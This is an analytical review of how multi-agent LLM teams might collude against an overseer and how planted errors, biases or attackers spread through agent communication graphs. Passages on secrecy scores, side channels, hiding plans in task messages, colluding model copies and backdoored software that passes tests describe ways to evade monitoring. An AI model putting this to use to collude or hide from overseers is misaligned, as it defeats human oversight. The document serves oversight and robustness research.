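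A simpler version, with made-up payoffs, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose all ten agents are colluding. In each round, a cheat gains one unit from each partner who hasn't yet heard about the cheating and loses one unit from each who has. A partner at distance d is profitable for d rounds and costly ever after, so its total value to the cheat is

(1 − 2δ^d)/(1 − δ)

If we add this up over nine partners, cheating brings no gain when the sum of δ^d is at least 4.5. In the fully connected group, all nine partners are one step away, so the condition is 9δ ≥ 4.5 and δ must be at least 0.5. In the star, a leaf is one step from the hub and two steps from the other eight leaves, so the condition is δ + 8δ² ≥ 4.5 and δ must be at least 0.69.

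| Structure | Member most tempted to cheat | Smallest δ that deters it | Average rounds this implies |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fully connected group | any | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Ring with links to the agent opposite | any | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| Star | leaf | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Ring | any | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| Hierarchy | worker | 0.78 | 4.6 |
| One-way chain | last agent | none is enough | – |

A team that lasts three rounds on average could therefore sustain this conspiracy if it were fully connected or read a shared board every round, but not with the other structures. In the one-way chain, no colleague reads the last agent's output, so none can punish that agent.

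The hub of a star needs a δ of only 0.50 and the root of the hierarchy 0.65, because other agents learn of their cheating quickly. The agents at the edge are the weak points of a team-wide conspiracy, which suggests that an overseer looking for an informer should start with them.

The gap between a ring and a fully connected group widens as the group grows. In one of Wolitzky's examples, with δ at 0.9, a ring of 11 players can sustain a contribution of about 54 units from each member, and a ring of 1,001 players about 324. His formula for a fully connected group gives 81 and 810,000 for the same two sizes. The ring gains less from its extra members because most of them are too far from a potential cheat to affect the decision to cheat.

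Making the graph sparse does less to prevent collusion when the coalition is small or its members are patient. In the illustration, two colluders who share an edge need a δ of only 0.5, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. According to Nava's survey of research on repeated games in networks, the classical results make network structure mostly irrelevant to cooperation when players interact often enough. In the table, every structure except the chain passes once δ reaches 0.8. The illustration also assumes that members will punish cheating, but an agent that learns of it might prefer to stay quiet and keep benefiting from the cooperation of those who haven't heard. All-or-nothing choices can create this problem, which Wolitzky's players avoid because they can adjust their contributions by tiny amounts.

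Colluders must also know whom to punish, which depends less on distance than on who can observe whom. In *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996) let players report publicly on those they observe. If at least two others observe each player and the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. With only one observer, the others cannot tell whether the accuser or the accused is lying. Every agent in the ring has two observers, while a leaf of the star or a worker in the hierarchy has one. By this measure, the ring looks better for colluders than the star, the reverse of the order in the table. But the result assumes that everyone hears the reports, which is true of a ring with a shared board but not of a ring alone.

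In Laclau's *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2012), players have even less information, since they see their own payoffs but not what their neighbours did. Patient players who can communicate can sustain the same wide range of outcomes if and only if no two of them have the same set of neighbours. In a star, every leaf has the hub as its only neighbour, so a hub that notices a loss can't work out which leaf caused it. Two workers under one manager pose the same problem. The ten-agent ring and the fully connected group both meet the condition.

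### Staying hidden

The links that let colluders police one another can also give them away. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, score a secret group by multiplying two numbers:

score = I × S

I, the ease of communication, is the number of ordered pairs of members, n(n − 1), divided by the sum of the distances between the members of each pair. It is 1 if everyone is one step from everyone else, and it falls as paths get longer. S is secrecy, the average share of the group that stays unexposed when the authorities catch one member. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out the simplest version, in which every member is equally likely to be caught and each neighbour of the caught member is exposed with probability p. Catching a member with d neighbours then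 exposes (1 + pd)/n of the group on average, including that member.

In the fully connected ten-agent team with p at 0.2, a captured member exposes 1.8 of the other nine on average, which leaves 72% of the group unexposed. Every pair is directly linked, so I is 1 and the score is 0.72. In the star, members have 1.8 links on average, so a capture exposes an average of 0.36 colleagues and leaves 86% of the group unexposed. But most pairs of agents are two steps apart, which lowers I to 0.56 and the score to 0.48. If p rises to 0.8, one capture exposes most of the fully connected group, and the star scores higher.

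| Structure | Ease of communication (I) | Score if p = 0.2 | Score if p = 0.8 | Score if p = 1 and central members are likelier to be caught |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fully connected group | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Star | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Ring with links to the agent opposite | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Hierarchy | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Ring | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

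For groups of any size, the star and the fully connected group score the same when p is exactly 0.5. More generally, Nasution and Elfida (2013) state in *Terrorist Network* that no connected graph scores higher than the fully connected group when p is 0.5 or less, and none scores higher than the star when p is 0.5 or more.

In the last column of the table, the authorities are more likely to catch some members than others. The documentation for *R/secrecy.R*, a program that calculates the measure, suggests that equal chances are reasonable when an operation is just starting, but that central members attract more attention later. In Lindelauf and colleagues' formula, a member's chance of capture is proportional to its number of links plus one, and a captured member is assumed to give away all its neighbours. The star's hub then has a 36% chance of being caught instead of 10%, and its capture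 exposes everybody. With p at 1, this change alone lowers the star's score from 0.40 to 0.29. The ring's score stays at 0.25 because all its members are equally central.

In this case, the ring with links to the agent opposite is the best of the five structures. This fits Lindelauf and colleagues' general finding that reinforced rings, wheels and windmill shapes do best when exposure depends on position. It is awkward for designers, because the same graph, with only 15 edges, can also tolerate a liar. The graph is also hard to break up, since the authorities would have to remove three members to split it, whereas removing the hub of a star leaves nine isolated agents. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* reports that networks which balance secrecy against communication generally withstand the capture of their best-connected members.

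Unlike the police, an overseer of LLM agents often knows the intended graph and can choose where to look. *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) analyses a contest between someone who designs a network to hide in and someone who searches it. The best designs for hiding are a ring or a core whose members each have one leaf attached. Suppose that inspecting an agent also reveals its neighbours, and that one guilty agent has picked its position to avoid discovery. An overseer that searches as well as possible always finds this agent in the star or the fully connected group, but finds it a third of the time in the hierarchy, 30% of the time in the ring, and 20% of the time in a core of five agents with one leaf on each. The star's good score for secrecy therefore depends on the overseer picking agents at random, and inspecting the hub first removes most of the benefit.

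The scores also give communication and secrecy equal weight, because they multiply I by S, and this would not suit a coalition that needs to exchange only one message. The calculation stops after one step, although investigators who have found a second member would presumably look for a third. The 2019 review describes a separate analysis in which surveillance will probably detect a fully connected group once it has about 1/(2p²) members. That is 50 members if p is 0.1, but only 12 or 13 if p is 0.2, so a modest improvement in surveillance sharply reduces how large a group can stay hidden.

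Real groups may not optimise for secrecy either. The same review cites studies which found that the cells behind attacks in Madrid and South East Asia grew denser as the attacks approached and did not seem to reorganise much to hide their communications. One proposed explanation is that rearranging a network takes effort, which people who feel safe put into the attack instead. If so, the scores show which structure a careful coalition would choose, but an overseer may find a different one.

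For LLM teams, p depends mainly on logging. If the overseer reads complete logs, any captured agent's context window reveals everyone who wrote to that agent, so p is 1. A side channel that leaves no record brings p close to 0, where a fully connected group does best. The formula has no term for messages that the overseer reads but doesn't understand. A coalition that hides its plan in ordinary task messages could have a low effective p even with complete logs.

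### Supervisors who side with the people they watch

In a hierarchy, the overseer may know what the workers do only from their managers' reports. In Jean Tirole's 1986 model of this arrangement, a principal owns the project, and an agent does the work and knows something the principal doesn't, such as how easy the job was. A supervisor sometimes finds evidence of what the agent knows and can either give it to the principal or pretend to have found nothing. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent can offer the supervisor a share of that money to stay silent.

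The University of Oslo's *lecture 4 decentralization* calculates what it costs to prevent this. Suppose the supervisor's silence is worth 1 to the agent, and a bribe that costs the agent 1 is worth only k to the supervisor, because secret payments are wasteful. The principal can outbid every bribe by paying the supervisor k for each damaging report. If k is 0.8 and evidence turns up a quarter of the time, this costs the principal 0.2 on average. The principal could recover that 0.2 by charging the supervisor for the job in advance, but only if the supervisor has savings.

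A supervisor can also take a bribe to stop looking for evidence. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility and a cost of supervising to Tirole's model. In the extended model, the principal can ignore such bribes if supervision costs little and is likely to find evidence. Otherwise they are a separate problem, which is harder to audit because a supervisor that never looked has no evidence to conceal.

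One response is to stop asking for reports. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) models an architect who draws up a blueprint and a builder who works from it. The builder can tell whether the architect made an effort, but nobody else can tell whether the builder did. If the client asked the builder to report on the architect, a lazy architect would offer the builder part of the fee for a good report. The client can avoid needing a report by hiring only the builder, paying only if the project succeeds, and leaving the builder to hire and pay the architect.

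A made-up example shows when this works well. Suppose working costs the architect and the builder 1 each, and the project succeeds 80% of the time if both work, 40% if only one does and 20% if neither does. If the client could see everything, getting both to work would cost 2. With an honest report from the builder, it would cost 3, because the client can't see the builder's own effort and has to offer a large enough reward for success to motivate it. If the builder couldn't see the architect's effort either, it would cost 4. Hiring only the builder would cost 3, the same as with an honest report.

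Now suppose the project succeeds 70% of the time if only the builder works, and 80% if the architect works too. Because the architect's effort adds so little, the builder is tempted to save the architect's fee. To prevent that, the client has to promise the builder 10 for a success, which costs 8 on average. Delegation therefore costs the client more when the hidden work makes less visible difference to the result. Baliga and Sjöström find that in some other cases the client should put the architect in charge, or pay both and let them make a side deal.

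Their general result is that the best form of delegation does as well as any scheme of public reports when the architect and builder can collude. This assumes that everyone can verify whether the project succeeded, that the colluders can enforce their side deals, and that neither can pay a bribe with money it doesn't have. The reports and wages must also be public, because secrecy can favour the client. If nobody can check whether the builder informed on the architect, the architect can't tell whether a bribe worked. That advantage disappears if the client can collude too, since the client would then persuade one of them to send whatever report reduces the other's pay.

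Other models support delegation under different conditions. Baliga and Sjöström describe one by Laffont and Martimort in which each agent knows only its own costs. In that model, delegation does strictly better than central control if the principal must offer anonymous contracts, which can't treat the agents differently. Asseyer (2020), in *Collusion and delegation under information control*, finds that the principal should delegate dealings with the agent to the supervisor if the supervisor has a large budget or production is worth little. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, show that even a corruptible supervisor whose reports can't be verified has some value whenever it and the agent each know something the other doesn't. This private information makes it harder for them to strike a deal.

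### When the colluders are copies of one model

Most of these safeguards work by making bribes expensive. But if a manager and its worker are copies of one language model and want the same outcome, the manager needs no bribe to keep quiet, so the principal has nothing to outbid, and a lack of money doesn't restrain either of them. Baliga and Sjöström cite a result by Itoh that comes close to this case. When colluders can share gains freely and see all of each other's efforts, the principal gains nothing by asking them for reports, because they will send whatever serves their joint interest. Copies with a shared goal would behave the same way without having to share gains.

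The discipline model is much less relevant for the same reason. Slow punishment by a distant partner matters only if some member is tempted to cheat the others. If no member is tempted, a ring can sustain collusion as well as a fully connected group can, and even a team that lasts one round can collude.

But copies of the same model can have different goals. If the worker is instructed to finish the task and the manager to find faults, the two may be at odds, and incentives could matter again. Collusion may also never start if the model tends to report misconduct, because the worker can expect the manager to report it.

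The results about distance and exposure apply best to LLM agents because they don't depend on motives. Copies of the same model may think of the same plan independently, but they still need messages to settle details that only one of them knows, such as which file to alter or whether another agent has already altered it. A worker also may not know what its manager has read. This preserves some of the mutual ignorance that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found useful to the principal, unless the two can freely message each other about what they know.

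Judging the team by its results also carries over to LLM agents, since an overseer that runs its own tests on the finished work doesn't depend on a manager's honesty. But Baliga and Sjöström's client only wants the building to succeed. A coalition of agents might deliver software that passes every test but contains a back door, and an overseer that looked only at the test results would reward the coalition.

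## Experiments that plant an error or bias in an LLM team

Researchers study how errors spread among real agents by planting an error in a team and counting how many agents adopt it. Some replace or insert a single message and let the team carry on as normal. Others use a persistent attacker, an agent instructed to defend a wrong answer in every round.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NetSafe*, concluded that highly connected teams are more vulnerable to an attacker, whereas Chataigner and colleagues found that a planted bias changed fewer decisions in fully connected teams than in chains. The chain was the safest structure on two of the three tasks in *NetSafe* but among the most exposed in Chataigner and colleagues' study. The experiments differed in much more than the graph, and these other differences explain much of the conflict.

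### The early experiments

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared six ready-made frameworks running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It sorted them into linear teams, which pass work one way, flat teams, where all members talk to one another, and hierarchical teams, where a higher agent judges or combines the others' work. Each team had one faulty agent. Either the agent was instructed to make mistakes that were hard to spot, or software corrupted a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of its messages.

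Across programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation, performance fell by an average of 5.5% in the hierarchical teams, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. (The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% under the two methods.) Huang and colleagues suggest that hierarchies did best because the agent at the top saw several versions of the same answer and could notice when one was wrong.

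That explanation is plausible, but the teams also differed in software, size and roles. On three of the four tasks, the only flat team was CAMEL, which has two agents. Two agents can be linked in only one way, so CAMEL is no denser than a two-agent chain, and the comparison is weak evidence about density.

The faulty agent was also always a worker, never the judge. In a smaller programming test, Huang and colleagues moved the fault to the agent that assigns the work. In the linear framework MetaGPT, the team scored 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. CAMEL scored 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 when the agent instructing the assistant was faulty. They didn't run this test on the hierarchical teams, whose advantage may depend on having a leader that isn't faulty.

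Yu and colleagues varied the communication graph while keeping the software and model the same. Six copies of GPT-4o-mini each answered a question alone, then revised their answers over ten rounds after reading their neighbours' latest answers and reasons. One of the six was a persistent attacker. The team made no joint decision, so the score is the average accuracy of the five honest agents. The questions were 153 true-or-false facts, 127 commonsense questions and 113 maths problems.

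| Graph | Attacker's position | Change on facts (points) | Change on commonsense | Change on maths |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Two-way chain | end | −9.3 | +0.5 | −2.8 |
| Ring | any | −15.7 | −2.5 | −3.2 |
| Binary tree | root | −18.8 | −5.7 | −4.6 |
| "Star" | hub | −28.2 | −10.6 | −2.0 |
| Fully connected group | any | −13.7 | −5.4 | −1.2 |

The main evidence that connectivity is dangerous is the largest fall in accuracy, from 95.03% to 66.80%. But the fully connected group, which has the most edges of the five groups, lost less accuracy than the tree on all three tasks and less than the ring on two of them.

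The graph with the largest fall also doesn't seem to be a pure star. Yu and colleagues report that its network efficiency, the average of 1/distance over all pairs of agents, is 0.833. A six-agent star has an efficiency of 0.667, while 0.833 is the value for a wheel, in which the five outer agents are also linked in a ring. Their centrality scores match an attacker at the hub of the wheel, the root of the tree and the end of the chain. The attacker's position therefore changed along with the graph, and the 28-point fall shows the effect of an attacker at the hub.

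The Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which agents average what they hear, gives a similar ranking. With the weights from the earlier worked example and the attacker in the positions above, honest agents' average belief in the false claim settles at 0.21 in the chain, 0.38 in the ring, 0.44 in the fully connected group, 0.45 in the tree and 0.57 in the wheel. The losses on commonsense questions follow this order. The losses on facts do too, except that the ring and the fully connected group swap places, but the maths results don't fit.

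### How much a bad hub matters

Abedini and colleagues tested an attacker at the hub of a star, at a leaf of the same star and in a fully connected group, to separate the effect of the attacker's position from that of the network's structure. Each team had six agents running on one of six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The attacker received a random wrong answer to a commonsense or tool-choice question, framed as its own belief, and defended it for ten rounds. They used only questions that every honest agent got right at the end of a discussion without an attacker. They then counted how many honest agents started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one.

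An attacker converted 65% of the honest agents from the hub, 33% in the fully connected group, and 24% from a leaf. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts this order. Larger teams generally resisted better, but going from four agents to eight helped less when the attacker was at the hub.

If the attacker is equally likely to be any of the six agents, the star's average is (65 + 5 × 24)/6, or about 31%, almost the same as the fully connected group's 33%. The star's risk is concentrated in the hub, so it is the better choice if designers can secure that agent, but the worse one if an attacker can pick its target.

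The gap between hub and leaf was wider in an experiment by Xie and colleagues, who planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. They tested four-agent teams with star graphs in two frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. Every agent in both teams adopted the notice when it started with the hub, but when it started with a leaf, the adoption rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

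Chataigner and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted a bias only once. When they replaced the hub's first answer in a five-agent star, about 27% of the leaves' decisions and 22% of the hub's own later decisions changed. Replacing the answers of one, two or three leaves had almost no effect on the hub, but replacing all four changed about 13.5% of its final decisions. These figures are for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that was among the most easily swayed they tested. For several other models, the effect on the hub grew steadily with each additional biased leaf.

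### Two kinds of chain

Chataigner and colleagues gave all five agents the same record of a person and asked them to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000, would commit another crime within two years or would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The planted answer was always "true" for a man and "false" for a woman, and it came with an openly sexist reason. The researchers counted how many later decisions differed from those in a matching run with nothing planted. They tested 1,000 records per task, split equally between men and women and between true and false cases.

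One experiment compared a fully connected group, a mesh in which each agent reads three of the other four, a star, a one-way chain and a one-way ring. In the fully connected group and the mesh, later decisions barely changed until four of the five answers were biased. Even then, only 12% of Qwen3-8B's later decisions changed in the fully connected group and 10% in the mesh. In the chain, a single biased answer had a large effect from any position. In teams running on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, one of Google's open-weight models, a biased answer from the first agent changed 17% of later decisions, and one from the fourth changed 30%.

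Planted answers affected fairness even more. Chataigner and colleagues measured the gap between men and women in the share of true cases that the team identified. With Qwen3-8B, planted answers widened this gap by up to 70 percentage points in the chain and 61 in the ring. In the fully connected group, they widened it by at most 25 points, which required four biased agents.

The chain in Yu and colleagues' experiment did much better, but the two chains have little in common. In Yu and colleagues' chain, messages run both ways, so the agent next to the attacker also hears from an honest neighbour, and all six agents answer alone before they read anything. In Chataigner and colleagues' chain, each agent after the first reads one earlier answer before forming its own, and speaks only once. Yu and colleagues' score also includes agents up to five steps from the attacker, while Chataigner and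 colleagues' measure counts only the agents that come after the planted answer.

Whether an agent has already answered seems particularly important. The table below covers only agents whose incoming messages were all planted, so the share of biased messages is the same in each row. All figures are for Qwen3-8B.

| Agent | Planted answers it read | Had it already answered? | Decisions changed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
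| Second agent in the chain | 1 | no | about 25% |
| Third agent in the chain | 1 | no | 32% |
| Leaf of the star | 1 | no | about 27% |
| First agent in the ring, answering again at the end | 1 | yes | about 14% |
| Hub of the star | 4 | yes | about 13.5% |
| Fifth agent in the fully connected group | 4 | yes | well under 16.5% |

An agent that had already answered changed its answer about half as often, even when there were four biased agents instead of one. Part of the fully connected group's advantage may therefore come from having every agent answer independently first. Designers could do the same with a sparse graph.

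An earlier answer doesn't always help, though. When Chataigner and colleagues planted the bias in the ring's fourth agent instead of its fifth, the fifth agent put the bias into its own words, and the first agent's final answer changed 28% of the time. They suggest that the first agent could recognise and resist an openly sexist message but not a paraphrase of it. If so, passing an error through an extra agent can make it more persuasive by removing the signs that it is an error.

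A decision can also change without the team adopting the planted bias. In chains, Gemma-4-26B-A4B changed many decisions but tended to move away from the planted answer. Some models change their decisions between runs even with nothing planted. Qwen3.5-9B did so on 16% to 39% of decisions, depending on the task and structure, and planting an answer didn't clearly push the rate beyond that range.

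To check whether the content of the bias mattered, Chataigner and colleagues planted random answers in teams running on Qwen3-8B, with reasons unrelated to gender. These often changed more decisions than the sexist answers did, but not in any consistent direction. The ranking, in which chains and rings change most, therefore partly reflects how easily they are disturbed. The sexist answers pulled Qwen3-8B's decisions towards the bias, so for that model the ranking also reflects how far the bias spread.

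### Whether agents have a reason to object

A claim spreads most easily when no agent has a reason to reject it, as with a random codeword. Xie and colleagues gave a codeword to one agent in a team of five and ran the team for five rounds, 20 times for each communication graph. By the end, the codeword had reached 100% of agents in the star, 98% in the fully connected group, 92% in the one-way chain and 82% in a chain with a few backward links. The graph affected how fast the codeword spread, but most agents ended up repeating it in every graph.

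At the other extreme, agents almost always reject some claims. Yu and colleagues asked teams to judge whether statements were biased while an attacker argued for the wrong verdict. Honest agents were at least 99.8% accurate in the last round in all five communication graphs. In another test, they surrounded one honest agent with five that produced harmful text. On a scale from 0 to 1, an automated filter gave the attackers' messages an average score of 0.920 and the honest agent's 0.097. Communication structure could make little difference here because the attacks hardly spread.

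This resistance to bias differs from Chataigner and colleagues' results, but the tasks also differed. Yu and colleagues' agents had to recognise a biased statement, while Chataigner and colleagues' agents had to make a decision about a person after reading a biased answer. Some of the agents in the second study wrote that gender should not affect the prediction but still reversed their decision. They treated a woman's education or investment income as insufficient evidence, although they had accepted the same facts before reading the biased answer. An overseer who searched their explanations for sexist reasoning would therefore have missed some of the biased decisions.

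Between these extremes, the graph matters more, and its effect can change with the task. On Yu and colleagues' maths problems, the wheel and the fully connected group lost the least accuracy, although the wheel had lost by far the most on the other two tasks. Accuracy in the fully connected group rose at first despite the attacker, from 87.1% to 89.6% after two rounds. A likely reason is that agents can check a calculation themselves, so a dense graph gives them more chances to learn from a correct solution. On an obscure fact, an agent can do little more than compare other agents' claims. The differences on maths are only a few percentage points, however, so the exact order may not be reliable.

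Tasks with checkable answers can be more vulnerable to a faulty agent. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a faulty agent reduced performance by 22.6% on programming, the largest drop of any task, and by 4.7% on translation. One wrong line can make a whole program fail, whereas a slightly worse sentence does little harm to a translation. The damage seems to depend on whether other agents can spot the particular error. Teams handled broken syntax better than code that ran but did the wrong thing. Sometimes an obvious planted error even helped, because another agent sent the code back and the revision also fixed a bug that had been there from the start. But a comment claiming that the bug had been corrected could persuade agents to accept faulty code.

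The wording of a false message can also matter more than the communication graph. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted one false message into six frameworks and checked whether the error reached the final product. A bare false claim rarely reached it, although one combination of framework and task had a failure rate of 46.7%. When they presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, the error reached the final product in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks.

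CrewAI was the exception, with a rate between 32% and 52%. LangGraph has the same star-shaped graph but failed in every run under the same wording. Teams with the same graph can therefore get very different results because of how their software routes and reuses messages.

The choice of model affects the result about as much as whether the attacker is at the hub or at a leaf. In one of Abedini and colleagues' comparisons, the share of honest agents that an attacker converted, averaged over the three arrangements, ranged from 9% with GPT-OSS-120B to 49% with Ministral-3-14B.

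### Repetition and voting

The results may also conflict because Yu and colleagues' attacker kept arguing for ten rounds, while Chataigner and colleagues planted their biased answers once. A dense graph might limit the effect of a single bad message but let a persistent attacker reach every agent.

Repetition increases the damage. In Chataigner and colleagues' fully connected group, the agents whose answers had been replaced began to recover after one more round of discussion, whereas in Yu and colleagues' version, accuracy on facts fell by 5.8 points after two rounds and by 13.7 points after ten.

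But repetition doesn't explain the ranking of the graphs. After only two rounds, the losses on facts were 4.2 points in the chain, 5.8 in the fully connected group, 8.0 in the tree, 8.1 in the ring and 10.6 in the wheel. The order after ten rounds was the same, except that the tree and the ring swapped places. Xie and colleagues' results also show that one message from the attacker can be enough if other agents believe it and repeat it.

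Voting explains part of Chataigner and colleagues' result, since only their fully connected group and mesh used it. In one test with four biased answers in the mesh, 10% of the individual Qwen3-8B agents' decisions changed but only 5% of the team's did, so voting halved the effect. But even before the vote, agents in the fully connected group and the mesh had changed fewer decisions than agents in the chain. Voting can't explain the results of Yu and colleagues or Abedini and colleagues, because both studies counted individual answers.

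### Which comparisons isolate the graph

| Experiment | Agents per team | Models | What was planted | What changed along with the graph |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Huang and colleagues | 2–5 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | a faulty worker | software, team size, roles |
| Yu and colleagues | 6 | GPT-4o-mini | a persistent attacker | attacker's position |
| Xie and colleagues, six frameworks | 3–4 | not named | a false notice or message | software, speaking order |
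| Xie and colleagues, codeword | 5 | not named | a meaningless codeword | nothing they report |
| Abedini and colleagues | 6 | six models | a persistent attacker | attacker's position, reported separately |
| Chataigner and colleagues | 5 | five models | one to four biased answers | speaking order, decision rule |

The codeword test and Abedini and colleagues' experiment come closest to varying only the graph. Density had a modest effect in both. The codeword reached 98% of agents in the fully connected group and 92% in the chain. A persistent attacker converted 33% of honest agents in the fully connected group and 24% when placed at a leaf of the star. Moving the attacker from the leaf to the hub had a much larger effect.

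The two experiments also suggest when each mathematical model applies. The codeword behaved like a simple contagion, which extra edges mostly help to spread. Agents that had their own view of the answer behaved more like the averaging agents in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Extra edges can protect such agents, particularly if they would otherwise hear from only one agent.

The harm from density therefore depends on the kind of error a designer expects. Dense teams are better suited to questions that each agent can attempt independently than to containing plausible but false background details that nobody will check, such as an outdated file location. None of these studies ran the same chain with and without independent first answers, so they don't show how much of the chain's weakness comes from its graph and how much from its speaking order.

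## Experiments on cooperation and defection in LLM teams

Cooperation usually requires an agent to decide to trust its colleagues, whereas it can pick up their errors without making such a decision. Researchers study cooperation by having LLM agents play games in which each agent's payoff depends on what the others choose. In some games, cooperating is risky, but nobody gains by defecting if the others cooperate. In others, an agent does best by defecting. The communication graph seems to affect cooperation differently in the two kinds of game.

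### Why a costless message helps in the Stag Hunt

In the four-player Stag Hunt, players who hunt the stag get 10 points each if all four join and nothing otherwise, while a player who hunts the hare always gets 3. Each player does best by hunting the stag if they expect the other three to do so, and by hunting the hare if they don't, so the difficulty is in forming the same expectation.

Game theorists call messages cheap talk if they don't directly affect payoffs or bind the sender. Such messages are fairly credible in this game, because a player who plans to hunt the stag wants the others to know it, and one who plans to hunt the hare gets 3 points whatever the others do and so gains nothing by lying.

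In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) ran the game with four different models. Cooperation was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each agent could first broadcast a single word. In a group of two pairs of models from the same family, cooperation was 52.2% without messages and 100% with them.

### Telling agents that they can't see everything

El Mir and colleagues kept the one-word messages but varied who could read them. In the broadcast condition, every agent read every message, while in the ring and star conditions, agents read only their neighbours' messages. In the main experiment, Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models played together for five rounds, 20 times in each condition. All the experiments together covered six model families and 720 trials.

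The prompt described these limits in the "explicit" runs but not in the "silent" ones.

| | Broadcast | Ring | Star |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Explicit: rounds in which all four hunted the stag | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Silent: rounds in which all four hunted the stag | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Explicit: individual choices of the stag | 82% | 35% | 24% |
| Silent: individual choices of the stag | 100% | 100% | 88% |

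Agents in the silent ring missed as many messages as agents in the explicit ring, so missing messages alone can't explain the collapse. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents who know about hidden messages start to worry about what the unseen players intend, and choose the hare to be safe. *The Architecture of Illusion* (2026), a theoretical model of players who see only part of a network, likewise predicts that coordination is most stable when players see as much as possible.

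The two sets of prompts differed in more than disclosure, though. The explicit prompt also told agents, "Consider what unseen players might have said. Is it safe to cooperate?" An agent that becomes cautious after reading this is partly following the prompt's instructions.

The silent prompt left out the number of players, so a leaf that heard only from the hub could reasonably think it was playing a two-player game, which is much less risky. With three independent partners, stag is the better bet only if each partner is at least about 67% likely to choose it. With two partners the threshold is about 55%, and with one it is 30%.

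The broadcast results suggest that withholding the number of players affected how agents played. In a separate baseline, agents knew there were four players, read every message and got no description of who could see what. All four hunted the stag in 77% of rounds, compared with 100% in the silent broadcast condition. The filter removes nothing in a broadcast, so apart from chance, the main remaining difference is whether agents were told the number of players. The silent runs also deleted hidden players' past choices from the history, which made it harder for agents to see who had spoiled an earlier hunt.

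I would therefore not read the table as showing that rings and stars prevent cooperation.

The table better supports the claim that a prompt drawing attention to hidden colleagues makes agents cautious. A cleaner test would state the number of players in both versions and drop the leading question.

The mix of models also affected cooperation. In the explicit ring, Llama chose the stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, but DeepSeek chose it only 8% of the time and Mixtral 7%. A hunt succeeds only if all four choose the stag, so DeepSeek and Mixtral caused almost every hunt to fail.

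### One planted defector

El Mir and colleagues then replaced one agent with a script that always said "stag" but hunted the hare. The group could never succeed under these rules, so the useful measure is how often the other three agents kept hunting the stag.

| Condition | Others' choices of the stag | Others' average points per round |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Broadcast, no defector | 89% | 8.0 |
| Broadcast, one defector | 50% | 1.5 |
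| Star, defecting leaf | 28% | 2.2 |
| Star, defecting hub | 13% | 2.6 |

Cooperation in the explicit star was only 24% even with no defector, which may explain why the star appears to make a defector more damaging. If the prompts were otherwise the same, a defecting leaf did not measurably reduce it further. A defecting hub cut cooperation from 24% to 13%, the same proportional drop as in the broadcast condition.

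Cooperating less was also the better response here, since the others should take the hare once a defector is certain to spoil every hunt. They earned the most under the defecting hub because they gave up on the stag soonest there. In the broadcast condition, they chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Their written reasoning shows that they had noticed the defection, but many kept choosing the stag. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to the hare for good and averaged 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama tended to persist and averaged 0.45.

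This split between models mostly held in groups of two to six, although GPT-4o's behaviour varied with the other agents in its group. In one set of trials, it hunted the hare from the first round in 8 of 13 cases, before any other agent had defected.

### When defecting pays

Unlike the Stag Hunt, a public-goods game rewards an agent for betraying a group that is cooperating. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) gave ten copies of a small Qwen model 20 tokens each per round. The agents could keep their tokens or put them in a pool, which the software multiplied by five and shared equally. Each contributed token therefore returned five tokens to the group but only half a token to the contributor.

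Ilami and Heydari varied only which agents could see which others' past choices. The agents couldn't send messages, but all of them were told the group's total. The group's total payoff, with early rounds weighted more heavily, was much higher when agents saw none of one another's individual choices (9,299) than when they saw everyone's (5,514). Those payoffs correspond to contributing about 66% and 29% of all tokens.

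In mathematical models of cartels, visibility supports cooperation because members who see cheating punish the cheater. In this game, agents mostly moved towards the choices they saw, and low contributions spread. An agent also can't punish one colleague without withholding its tokens from everyone.

When Ilami and Heydari held the number of links fixed, groups did worst on a "barbell" graph, which has two clusters joined by a narrow bridge. In the three games where individual and group interests conflicted, these groups earned 13% to 33% less than groups on the best graph. A graph with a few well-connected hubs did best in all three games, though less decisively. Ilami and Heydari suggest that low contributions become entrenched within each of the barbell's clusters, but with only four graphs they couldn't tell which feature was responsible.

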